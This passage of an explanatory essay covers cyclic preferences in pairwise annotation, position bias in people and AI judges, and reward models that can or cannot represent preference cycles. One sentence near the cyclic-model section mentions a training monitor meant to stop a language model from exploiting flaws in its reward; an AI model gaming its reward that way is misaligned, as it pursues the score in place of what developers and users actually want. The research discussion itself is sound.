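| One answer per pair, forming a cycle | A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B | 27% each |
| 3 to 0, 3 to 0, 2 to 1 | A, B, C | 86% |
| 3 to 0, 3 to 0, 3 to 0 | A, B, C or B, C, A or C, A, B | 33% each |

With one answer per pair, any choice among the three leading rankings is arbitrary and probably wrong, since each has only a 27% chance of being her true ranking. With three answers per pair, A, B, C becomes a well-supported choice if her only inconsistency is choosing A over C once. If she gives the same answer each time she sees a pair, the repetition doesn't help, because the three preferences in the cycle are equally strong.

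The last row also casts doubt on the assumption that she has a fixed ranking. With a 20% error rate, someone with a fixed ranking would give unanimous answers that form a cycle only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 16% for a cycle of single answers. A few such unanimous cycles are still likely to occur by chance in a project with many items. When Maas and colleagues simulated judges who had a true order, 10% of the datasets with 15 items and three repetitions contained a cycle of unanimous preferences. With five repetitions, only 1% did.

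The same reasoning applies to votes from different people. In the earlier example with ten annotators, C beat A by 6 votes to 4. If the annotators had all tossed coins, the vote would have been at least that uneven 75% of the time, so reversing this preference overrules hardly any evidence. A beat B by 9 votes to 1, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven only 2% of the time. But in the earlier example of Condorcet's paradox, all three majorities were 200 to 100, so the votes provide no evidence for any particular way of breaking the cycle.

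A program can measure how firm its choice is by comparing the best ranking with the runner-up. With the ten annotators, the best ranking overrules a margin of 2 and the runner-up, C, A, B, overrules a margin of 6. If two of the annotators who preferred B to C changed their minds, the two rankings would be tied. Liu and colleagues show that for a certain class of preferences, which includes every set of three items, the runner-up always differs from the best ranking either by a swap of two neighbours or by moving the first item to the end or the last item to the front. For ten items, there are only eleven such alternatives to check. With other data, the runner-up may not be among these eleven, so a large gap suggests but doesn't prove that the best ranking is well ahead. A small gap is reason enough to report a tie or collect more answers.

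## Does it matter which item is shown first?

Collecting more answers helps only if the answers depend on the items. An annotator may instead favour the item on the left, or the one she reads first. This is called position bias. Her answer may also depend on the pairs she saw earlier in the session. Food scientists call this carry-over, because the taste of one sample lingers into the next. Swapping the two sides of a pair can cancel position bias but not carry-over.

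### A perfect score for copying the file

Suppose three summaries are equally good, and the annotator picks the one on the left with probability q. If a program assigns the sides at random for each comparison, each summary wins half the time, whatever q is. The results are then as random as coin tosses, and a quarter of triples are cyclic, even if she always picks the summary on the left.

A simple script may not randomise the sides. It may just go through the file and always put the earlier item on the left. Her answers can then form a cycle in two ways:

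- She picks left for A and B, left for B and C, and right for A and C. The probability is q × q × (1 − q).
- She picks right, right and left. The probability is (1 − q) × (1 − q) × q.

The sum is q(1 − q). The annotator answers like someone who believes the file order is the true ranking and occasionally makes a mistake, so the formula is the same as for a careless annotator with error rate 1 − q.

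The sides could also rotate, with A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A. Picking the same side all three times then produces a cycle, so the probability of a cycle is q³ + (1 − q)³.

| Chance of picking the left item | Cyclic triples, random sides | Earlier item always on the left | Rotating sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 9% | 73% |
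| 1.0 | 25% | 0% | 100% |

The same habit can therefore make her seem more consistent than a guesser, less consistent, or equally consistent. With ten equally good items in file order and q at 0.9, her expected coefficient of consistency is 0.73, compared with 0.25 for guessing. If she always picks left, the coefficient reaches its maximum of 1 and her ranking matches the file order.

Retesting her with the same layout wouldn't reveal the problem. At q = 0.9 she would repeat 82% of her answers, and a second annotator with the same habit would agree with her just as often. Pokharel and colleagues, who randomised the order of the two cases in each comparison, acknowledge that their consistency measures cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

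The rotating layout is the most balanced, since each item is on the left once, but it makes an annotator who always picks left look the least consistent. The same happens with any odd number of items if each is on the left in exactly half of its comparisons. Every item then gets the same number of wins, so the annotator's consistency coefficient is 0.

Position bias matters most when two items are close in quality. Suppose an annotator picks the left item 70% of the time when the items are equally good, and the bias multiplies the odds by the same factor in every pair. An item that would win 80% of the time without the bias then wins 90% of the time on the left and 63% on the right. An item that would win 95% of the time without the bias wins 98% on the left and 89% on the right. Swapping sides therefore changes the win rate by 40 percentage points for equal items, 27 for the 80% item and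 9 for the 95% item.

### How strongly do people favour a position?

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested whether order affects people's choices, using 75 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They took 25 questions and sampled 15 pairs of chatbots' answers to each. Three workers judged each set of 15 pairs in both orders, making 30 comparisons each. They were asked to choose the answer that was more coherent and fitted better with a reference answer. If a worker picked the same position both times, and so chose a different answer each time, the researchers counted the pair as biased.

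The workers picked their favoured position both times in 20% of pairs. Someone who guesses will pick the first position both times in about a quarter of pairs and the last position both times in another quarter, so the workers did somewhat better than guessing. How biased they were depends on the rate for the other position, which was no higher than 20%. If it was also close to 20%, they had no position bias and were just unreliable, with an error rate of about 28%. If it was close to zero, they chose the favoured position 60% of the time. The favoured position's true share of choices is therefore between 50% and 60%.

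Even this range may be too low for ordinary labelling. Each worker saw both versions of a pair within the same 30 comparisons, all about one question, so they may have remembered and repeated their first answer.

The instructions also told workers to open System A's answer first and then System B's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an answer's label from the effect of reading order. Some current labelling projects have the same problem. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required 16 annotators to read all of Report 1, then all of Report 2, before comparing them side by side. This stops people from choosing after a few paragraphs, but Report 1 always gets any advantage or disadvantage of being read first.

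In the psychology paper *First Is Best*, participants associated the first of two options more strongly with "better" in a test of automatic preference, but showed no significant preference for either position when asked directly (p = 0.78). An annotator who reads carefully and gives reasons will probably show little of this bias, but one who clicks quickly may favour the first item.

Christensen, Ennis and colleagues note in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that when people taste two identical samples, a sizeable proportion report a preference even if they are free to report none. These preferences cannot come from a difference between the samples, so position could easily affect them.

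The evidence that position affects judgements is mixed. In *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*, people rated three grape juices placed on the left, in the centre and on the right. Position significantly affected ratings for taste (p = 0.02), but not for colour or overall liking. If the three tests were independent, at least one result this extreme would occur by chance about 6% of the time. In *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, the serving order of almond drinks and vegan ramen affected ratings in the laboratory but not at home.

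*Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* investigated whether people who compare pupils' work respond to four features that should not count: appearance, handwriting, spelling and grammar, and whether an answer is wrong rather than missing. It did not investigate whether the side on which work is shown affects their judgements.

Position bias is probably modest in people who read carefully, but there is too little evidence for a project to assume that its own annotators have none.

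### What earlier pairs leave behind

Pairwise comparison gives some protection against carry-over. If a brilliant answer makes later ones look dull, an annotator who scores answers out of five will give the next one a lower score. If she compares pairs instead, both answers in the next pair will look dull, and her choice between them may not change.

The protection fails if the earlier pair affects only one of the two items. This can happen when the same item appears in consecutive pairs, as it did for the Microsoft assessors whose winning web page stayed on the screen. It also fails if the earlier pair changes the annotator's criterion, for example from accuracy to clarity.

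Effects of this kind are easier to find in long sequences. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* analysed ten years of tastings and reported a preference for the last whisky in long sessions. The analysis allowed for each whisky's age and alcohol content, but the tasters had drunk all the other whiskies by then, which may also have affected their preference. In the grape juice experiment, which used only three samples, neither carry-over nor the order of the juices had a significant effect on any rating.

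Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a slower kind of carry-over. Some annotators may move between reviewing distressing material and comparing chatbots' answers, and the strain of the first task could change what they reward in the second. If these changes are independent and centred on a stable preference, they average out over many labels. But if most annotators work under the same strain, their choices may shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels won't correct this.

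This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a plan for testing it but no measurements. They point out that preference datasets usually lack the records needed to test it. Timestamps are often available, but annotators' identities are less reliably available, and datasets usually omit what annotators had seen before, how long they had worked and when they took breaks.

A project can reduce the risk by shuffling the pairs separately for each annotator and keeping pairs with a common item apart. If everyone sees the same sequence, fatigue affects the same pairs for everyone and can look like a real preference. Shuffling separately spreads the effect of fatigue over all the pairs, so it mostly adds noise. Pairs can't be reordered as freely when a sorting program is used, because it chooses each question based on earlier answers.

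### Position bias in AI judges

The link between position bias and cycles is easier to study in AI judges than in people, because researchers can ask an AI judge about the same pair in both orders without the risk that it will remember its first answer. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used two older OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges compared answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard test set, taking three chatbots at a time. For each pair of answers, the researchers averaged the judge's preference over both orders, with two calls for each order.

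They counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. The table gives the share of prompts on which the judge's preferences were not transitive, with this rule and without it:

| The three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One far ahead of two close ones | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
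| Two close ones far ahead of a third | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments, like people's, contradicted each other most often when the chatbots were closely matched. Most of the contradictions from both judges came from ties, as they did for the crowd workers who could call two documents equivalent, and strict cycles, which contain no ties, were rare.

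GPT-3.5-Turbo had a low rate of strict cycles, but on more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places. Averaging the two orders therefore left many preferences close to 50%. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a bias towards longer answers, then decided the winner. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so the low rate is not a sign of good judgement.

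For GPT-4-Turbo, they also looked separately at the stable prompts, those on which all three preferences stayed the same after the swap. Among the closely matched chatbots, with ties counted, only one of the 217 stable prompts was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the roughly 590 others. Position bias probably contributed to these contradictions, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because closely matched answers make both cycles and changes of verdict more likely. Reducing position bias also doesn't necessarily reduce cycles. When the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo reason before answering, the number of stable prompts rose to 301, but the total number of non-transitive prompts rose from 68 to 153.

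The contradictions also affected rankings. AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often each beats a fixed baseline chatbot. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots using each of them as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings gave 61% of them the same place. Some of this instability is ordinary noise between close competitors. Comparing every chatbot with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model gave a ranking slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. With a correction for length, Kendall's correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 82.1% to 86.3%.

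Position bias has persisted in later models, though its direction varies. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for fifteen judges. The estimates imply that, given two equally good answers, Llama-3.1-8B would pick the first about 59% of the time, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B 75% and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite 21%. In *EigenBench* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku favoured the last answer and GPT 4.1 Nano the first. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI judge agreed with people's choices 63.0% of the time when their preferred answer came first and 69.3% when it came second. That judge therefore picked the second answer about 53% of the time, and people could plausibly have a bias that small too.

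The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says order bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. But close answers are also hard to judge for other reasons. *FiRE* (2026), a study of AI judges of translations, found that sensitivity to order could not fully explain why the judges agreed less with people on hard cases.

### Random sides

Randomising the sides takes almost no effort. In the evaluation described in *Command A* (2025), annotators compared the language model's answers with a competitor's, and a program shuffled the order to avoid position bias. Shuffling prevents the bias from systematically favouring either model, but it does not make any individual judgement less biased. An annotator who would choose the better item 80% of the time without position bias, and who picks left 70% of the time between equals, will choose the better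 item about 77% of the time with random sides.

Random assignment can also be uneven by chance. An item that appears in ten comparisons has about an 11% chance of being on the same side in at least eight of them. A project can avoid this by showing each item equally often on each side, or as nearly as possible.

If the program records which side each item appeared on, the project can also measure the bias without asking any extra questions. If the sides are assigned at random and there is no bias, the left item should win half the time. With 10,000 independent answers, the margin of error is about one percentage point. The project should also calculate the rate for each annotator, because half of them might favour the left and half the right, giving an overall rate of 50%. With 400 answers from one person, the margin is about five points, which is small enough to detect a strong bias but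 not a slight one.

### Both orders

Asking each question in both orders doubles the number of judgments but shows which answers depend on position. The annotator who always picks left will contradict herself on every pair. If the project treats each contradiction as a tie, it gets a three-way tie between A, B and C, which is correct for three equally good summaries.

*Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications* used a similar rule with 208 people tasting fermented milk. In a duo-trio test, each person tries a reference sample and then two others, one of which is the same as the reference. The tasters tended to prefer the sample they had matched to the first reference. The researchers repeated the test with the other product as the reference and counted anyone whose preference changed as having no preference.

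The rule creates ties, however, and the project should not deduce further ties from them, just as with ties that annotators declare themselves.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared showing their AI judges each pair in both orders with showing it once in a random order. Using both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction for closely matched chatbots. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, it slightly increased them because so many of its preferences turned into ties.

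With people, the reversed pair should be shown much later or to someone else, so that memory of the first choice does not hide the order bias. Using another annotator still shows each item once in each position, but the two annotators may disagree because their tastes differ.

### A bias term in the model

A project can also estimate the bias while fitting scores to the answers. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add a term b to the Bradley-Terry model:

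log-odds that i beats j = s(i) − s(j) + b if i comes first, or s(i) − s(j) − b if i comes second

The scores then describe preferences without the effect of position. This can work even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, the item that comes first alphabetically is always on the left, and the left item wins 70% of the time in every pair. If A's lead over B and B's lead over C came from differences in quality, the odds would multiply, and A would beat C about 84% of the time. A actually wins only 70% of the time, and the model attributes the gap to position. With 100 answers for each pair, though, the estimated bias is only a little over twice its standard error.

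With some layouts, more data cannot separate the effect of position from people's preferences between the items. If a company always shows its new chatbot's answers on the left and the old one's on the right, a preference for the new chatbot and a preference for the left lead to the same choices. Cai and colleagues prove that separating the two requires pairs that connect all the items and contain at least one loop in which the effects of position do not cancel. Showing a single pair in both orders creates such a loop.

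Averaging the two orders and then fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model is not quite the same as including position bias in the model. Suppose three items are equally spaced, so that without position bias the better of two neighbours wins 80% of the time, but the judge picks the first of two equal items 90% of the time. Averaged over both orders, the better neighbour wins only 64% of the time. From this, the ordinary model predicts that the best item will beat the worst 76% of the time, but the actual average is 82%. If the judge picks the first of two equal items only 70% of the time, the prediction is off by less than one percentage point.

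Fitting a single bias term means assuming that the bias is the same in every pair. *Fragile preferences* found that AI judges tended to favour the first option when both were good and the last when both were poor. In a mix of such pairs, the two tendencies could cancel out, leaving an estimated bias close to zero even though position had affected many answers.

Adding bias terms to a model can also make its ranking worse if the judge has no bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues simulated an unbiased judge and tried to identify the five best of 30 items. An ordinary model identified 86% of them on average, while a model with terms for position and elaborate wording identified 79%. They also prove that comparisons alone cannot separate the effect of an item's fixed properties, such as its length, from its quality. The effect of position can be separated because the same item can appear first in one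 comparison and second in another.

Cai and colleagues estimate a separate position effect for each of their 21 AI judges but none for people. Their method then adjusts the corrected AI scores to fit the human choices, so it also fits any position bias in those choices.

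## What does a model trained on cyclic labels learn?

Most developers train reward models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to people's choices. A single set of scores cannot match every choice in a cycle. AI researchers disagree about whether this loses anything, because they disagree about whether the cycles in the data are mistakes or real preferences.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have adapted to produce a number instead of text. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, s. For every pair in the training data, the developers calculate a loss:

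loss = −ln σ(s(winner) − s(loser)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The σ term is the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice. If the two answers have the same score, this probability is 1/2 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss approaches zero as the winner's score rises further above the loser's, and it grows without limit as the winner's score falls further below. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with larger changes for less expected results. If every answer had its own freely adjustable score, the scores would settle where each answer's predicted number of wins equalled its actual number.

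*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what must be true of annotators for the Bradley-Terry formula to hold. Each answer has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. If the biases vary independently from answer to answer and have the right distribution, the share of annotators who prefer one answer to another follows the formula. Annotators may then disagree a great deal, but neither their individual choices nor their majorities form a cycle.

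Suppose the labels contain a cycle: A over B, B over C and C over A, once each. To agree with all three labels, the scores would have to satisfy s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > s(A), which is impossible. The loss is lowest when all three answers have the same score, where it is ln 2 (about 0.69) per pair, the same as guessing. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 would agree with two of the three labels, but the average loss would rise to 0.92, because the wrong prediction adds more loss than the two right ones remove. The model therefore learns to score the three answers as equally good, although the annotator had a preference in every pair.

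Changing the loss function does not let the model represent a cycle. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier, which only has to put answers in the right order, but it still gives each answer one number.

### An uneven cycle

The compromise is less neat if some preferences are stronger than others. Suppose ten annotators judge each pair. A beats B by 8 votes to 2, B beats C by 8 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 4. A has 12 wins in total, B has 10 and C has 8. The fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C, which lead to these predictions:

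| Pair | Actual share of votes | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% for A | 57% for A |
| B against C | 80% for B | 57% for B |
| A against C | 40% for A | 63% for A |

The model underestimates the two strong preferences and gets the third one backwards. Its average loss is 0.675. Guessing gives 0.693, and predicting all three shares correctly gives 0.558, so the model achieves only about an eighth of the possible improvement over guessing.

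The ranking can also depend on how often each pair came up. If the project collects 100 votes on A and C, still with 60% for C, and only ten on each of the other pairs, C comes first with a score of 0.13 and A last with −0.13, even though nobody's preferences have changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general point that a reward model's scores depend on the mix of answers in its training data.

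The next stage of training can make the model strongly favour an answer whose score is only slightly higher. Developers usually train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(s/β), where s is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model gives answer A 93% of the time, B 6% and C less than 1%, even though six in ten annotators preferred C to A. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption and so has the same limitation.

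### Why perfect consistency breaks the fit

Labels without contradictions cause a different problem. Suppose the annotator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 give an average loss of 0.25, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give 0.09, and scores of 5, 0 and −5 give less than 0.005. Spreading the scores further apart always lowers the loss, so there is no best set of finite scores.

Without a penalty on large scores, the fit has a finite solution only if every item can be reached from every other by moving repeatedly from a winner to an item it beat. If this fails, some group of items has never been beaten by any item outside it, and raising all the group's scores by the same amount never increases the loss. If it holds, no group's scores can rise indefinitely above the rest, because the loss on at least one of the group's defeats would keep growing.

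A single contrary label can be enough to make the scores finite. If the annotator sees A and C again and this time prefers C, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C become 0.42, 0 and −0.42 instead of growing infinitely far apart. A cycle prevents any ranking from agreeing with all the labels, but it always meets the condition for finite scores among the items in it.

Real reward models rarely come near this condition. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, which had 1.7 million comparisons between 130 chatbots, or over 26,000 per chatbot. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so no cycle can form. If each answer had its own free score, fitting the model would push every winner's score towards infinity.

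This is prevented because the network calculates scores from the text, so similar answers get similar scores, and because developers usually stop after one or two passes through the data. A cycle can still appear between kinds of answer. If annotators tend to prefer brief answers to friendly ones, friendly to thorough, and thorough to brief, the network will learn to score the three kinds about equally, even if no individual answer was part of a cycle.

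### Cycles as errors

One response is to clean the labels before training. In the earlier example with five items, the one wrong answer, E over A, belonged to three circular triads, while no correct answer belonged to more than one. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) generalises this pattern with a theoretical analysis, finding that the more cycles an answer belongs to, the more likely it is to be wrong. Its method removes such answers.

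*ELSPR* (2025) likewise filters out judgements that do not fit a ranking with ties, which leaves about 80% of the data. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved answer selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most observed cycles are noise. All three studies used AI judges, so they are weak evidence about people. The improvement also does not show that the discarded cycles were mistakes, because a method that can only represent rankings should do better on data that fit a ranking either way.

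The largest effort of this kind is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. They describe the Bradley-Terry model as a "smooth surrogate" for preferences that are noisy and partly intransitive, and they look for the places where it fits badly:

- A language model first labels pairs by how objective and how controversial they are. About three quarters are objective, and a similar share have low controversy. Conflicting labels cluster in the rest.
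- The developers train a reward model, test it on labels that people have verified, and collect more labels for pairs similar to those it gets wrong.
- They train a second reward model on the human-verified labels alone. A pair from the remaining data survives if its label agrees with this model and also with either the first reward model or a panel of AI judges.

This left 26 million pairs. When the developers also used the 14 million discarded pairs in an experimental version, with the winner and loser swapped, their best model's average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. If most of the discarded labels had been legitimate preferences, reversing them should have lowered the score, so this is good evidence that many were wrong.

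The work by Liu, Zeng and colleagues is weaker evidence about cycles, because they look for labels that disagree with their models and do not search for cycles or count them. A reward model that gives each response a single score must disagree with at least one label in every cycle, so the pairs left after filtering cannot contain a cycle, real or accidental. They also ran the automatic filter on data that people had not labelled, because they had put all the originally human-labelled pairs into the earlier stage. They leave models that can represent cycles to future work.

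### A direction for each answer

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and builds a reward model that can represent cycles. Its general preference model gives each answer a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version, the vector is a direction, like an hour on a clock face, and an answer beats everything in the half circle clockwise from it. If A is at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the three are at 12, 1 and 2 o'clock, they form an ordinary ranking.

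The model gives each answer an angle, and the log-odds that one answer beats another are proportional to the sine of the difference between their angles. Larger versions give each answer several angles and add up the results, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough angles, the model can reproduce any set of pairwise preferences. It processes each answer once, so comparing 100 answers takes 100 runs, while a network that reads two answers together would need 4,950.

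Zhang and colleagues tested it on four small datasets of cycles, with 216 to 363 examples each. It predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A model that gives each item a single score can get at most two of the three preferences in a circular triad right, or 66.7%, and three of the four Bradley-Terry results came close to that limit. The limit is a more useful comparison than the one they make, which is with guessing, at 50%.

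Zhang and colleagues constructed the cycles from an AI system's ratings, not from people's choices. The ratings came from the UltraFeedback dataset and covered instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers where, for example, A was more honest than B, B more helpful than C, and C more honest than A. The loop appears only because the criterion changes from one pair to the next. The model was also trained and tested on the same dataset, though on different pairs. The 100% result therefore shows that the model can represent a cycle, but not that it can recognise one in people's reactions to new text.

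Zhang and colleagues also give examples meant to show cycles under a single criterion. In one, they compare three answers, A, B and C, about an arts centre in Mississippi. They suggest that some evaluators might prefer A to B for accuracy, others B to C because C describes the wrong institution, and others C to A for thoroughness. Nobody recorded such judgements, and the reasons again change from pair to pair. The four ratings listed for each answer add up to 17 for C, 14 for A and 13 for B, which gives a ranking with no cycle.

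On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the general preference model scored 82.3% with a small base model, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With a larger base model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. RewardBench tests only whether a model picks the better of two answers, so these gains may be unrelated to cycles. The extra dimensions may just make the network easier to train.

The language models trained with it also became wordier. In one comparison, answers averaged 3,249 tokens (word fragments), against 1,969 with the Bradley-Terry model. An AI judge preferred the wordier model's answers to a reference model's 41.5% of the time, against 38.6% with Bradley-Terry, but after a correction for length the figures were 39.0% and 40.4%. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this work with a monitor that adjusts the dimensions' weights during training, to stop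 the language model from exploiting flaws in the reward.

### Splitting the ranking from the cycle

A model that represents answers only as directions cannot always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth answer, D, beats all three. On a single clock, A, B and C would all have to lie in the half circle clockwise from D, but answers within one half circle form a ranking, not a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding clocks does not fully solve this, because for any fixed number of clocks there is a cycle for which the model cannot represent an answer that beats all its members.

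Their solution is to use a score and a direction together:

log-odds that i beats j = s(i) − s(j) + cyclic term(i, j)

The cyclic term has a maximum size, so an answer with a high enough score beats every member of any cycle.

In the uneven example, the log-odds are 1.39 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. Differences between scores always add up to zero around a loop, but these log-odds add up to 3.18, so the cyclic part is a third of that, 1.06, in each pair. Subtracting it leaves the ranking part, 0.33, 0.33 and −0.65. Apart from rounding, these are the differences between scores of 0.33 for A, 0 for B and −0.33 for C. The cycle is much stronger than the ranking in this example.

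The cyclic part can be large even if the majorities form no cycle. In an earlier example, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two rates imply that A beats C almost 99% of the time. The same calculation gives a cyclic part of 1.00 in each pair. A model with a cyclic term may therefore predict better even if the data contain no cycles.

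Huang and colleagues again constructed their test cycles from UltraFeedback, this time adding a fourth answer that beat the three in the cycle. The models' accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, as expected if a model gets the fourth answer's three pairs right and performs at chance on the other three. The models then learned the cycle. The combined model got through the first stage faster than the general preference model and ended with higher accuracy.

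The results on ordinary data are much closer. These are the average scores on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, with the best version of each model:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Score plus direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

With the larger base model, the plain Bradley-Terry model slightly beat the general preference model. Huang and colleagues emphasise the combined model's lead on questions with several equally good answers, 74.51% against 73.53%. That lead is a single question if the set had 102 questions, which these percentages fit. Removing one of the model's built-in constraints raised one version's score to 71.25%, so design details matter about as much as the cyclic term. The theory also requires the directions to average to zero, but in a trained model they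 did not, so the cyclic part probably captured some of the ranking too.

Better labels have made a much bigger difference. An earlier Skywork Bradley-Terry model, trained on about 80,000 pairs, scored 71.8% on RewardBench 2. The version trained on the 26 million cleaned pairs, with the same Llama base model, scored 84.1%. Part of that gain comes from the larger amount of data, but none of it required a model that can represent cycles.

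### Playing for the majority

Even a model that represents a cycle perfectly doesn't settle what the chatbot should say, because every answer in the cycle loses to another. Munos and colleagues treat the choice as a game. They first train a preference model, which takes two answers together and estimates the probability that a random person would prefer the first. Two players then each choose an answer, or a random mixture of answers, and try to produce the preferred one. The chatbot learns to play the strategy at the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

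If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. For a balanced cycle, it is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. In the uneven example, the chatbot should answer A and C three sevenths of the time each and B one seventh. No fixed answer would win more than half the time against it. The reward-trained chatbot gave A 93% of the time, so always answering C would beat it easily. In practice, Munos and colleagues penalize the chatbot for moving away from the original model and train it against a blend of its current and original versions.

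They argue that the Nash solution reflects a divided public better than maximising reward does. In their example, one group prefers A to B, a second prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 34%, 34% and 32% of people, a chatbot that maximises reward always answers A. If the shares shift to 33%, 33% and 34%, it always answers C. In both cases, the Nash solution gives each answer about a third of the time.

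It is less clear whether people would want a random mixture, which gives everyone an answer drawn by lottery instead of giving each group its favourite. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, also object that the Nash solution is designed for the worst possible opponent, which may be too pessimistic a goal for a chatbot that has no opponent.

Munos and colleagues compared models' summaries of online posts, using Google's language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The best Nash-trained model beat a reward-trained one 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues say that the comparison was not meant to show that either method is superior, and it does not show whether cycles affected the result. The judge's preferences do include a cycle. The reward-trained model beat a version trained against itself 51.1% of the time, that version beat one of the Nash-trained models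 50.1% of the time, and that Nash-trained model beat the reward-trained one 50.1% of the time. The cycle is probably due to chance, because the margins are so small.

### How much could a cyclic model gain?

None of these tests used cycles recorded from people, so the case for cyclic models depends on how common such cycles are. About 1% of triples were cyclic for trained web assessors, 3.7% for the pooled votes of crowd workers, and perhaps 8% for listeners judging unfamiliar sounds. If every prompt has three answers and each answer gets a single score, the best scores contradict one of the three preferences in each cycle, or 0.3%, 1.2% and 2.7% of all preferences at these rates. A cyclic model could predict at most that many more preferences correctly, and fewer if some cycles are mistakes that it should not learn. It might still estimate the strength of preferences better.

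Koriyama and Liang show that if the cyclic part is small, the result of Nash training is close to that of ordinary reward training, with each answer's average preference over the original model's answers as its reward. The first round of their version of Nash training approximately reproduces the reward-based result, and the cyclic part affects training only from the second round.

Defenders of cyclic models reply that developers pool labels from many people, which can create the circular majorities that Condorcet described even when each person is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can match every majority only if the majorities are transitive. *REBEL* (2024) adds that cycles become much more likely as the number of possible answers grows, and a chatbot has an enormous number to choose from. It cites high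 disagreement among annotators as a sign of this.

The logic is sound, but disagreement is poor evidence of cycles. The crowd workers disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, yet cycles were rare in their pooled votes. The argument about numbers is stronger. Training pushes a chatbot towards the highest-scoring answers, which are often close in quality, and cycles are concentrated among close competitors. A low average rate could therefore hide a higher one among the answers that matter most. Choosing the wrong one of these answers does little harm if they are nearly equal for everyone, but more if large groups of people strongly prefer different ones. In that case, a chatbot that adapted to each group would serve people better than one that answered at random. Learning who belongs to which group would take more than unlabelled pairs. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise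 choices alone cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed pool, and that this requires rankings of at least three answers.

A direct test would need several people's votes on all three pairs in each triple, with some votes held back from training. If the cycles are errors, a cyclic model should predict the held-back votes no better than a Bradley-Terry model. If they are real, it should do better specifically on the triples where the training votes formed a cycle.

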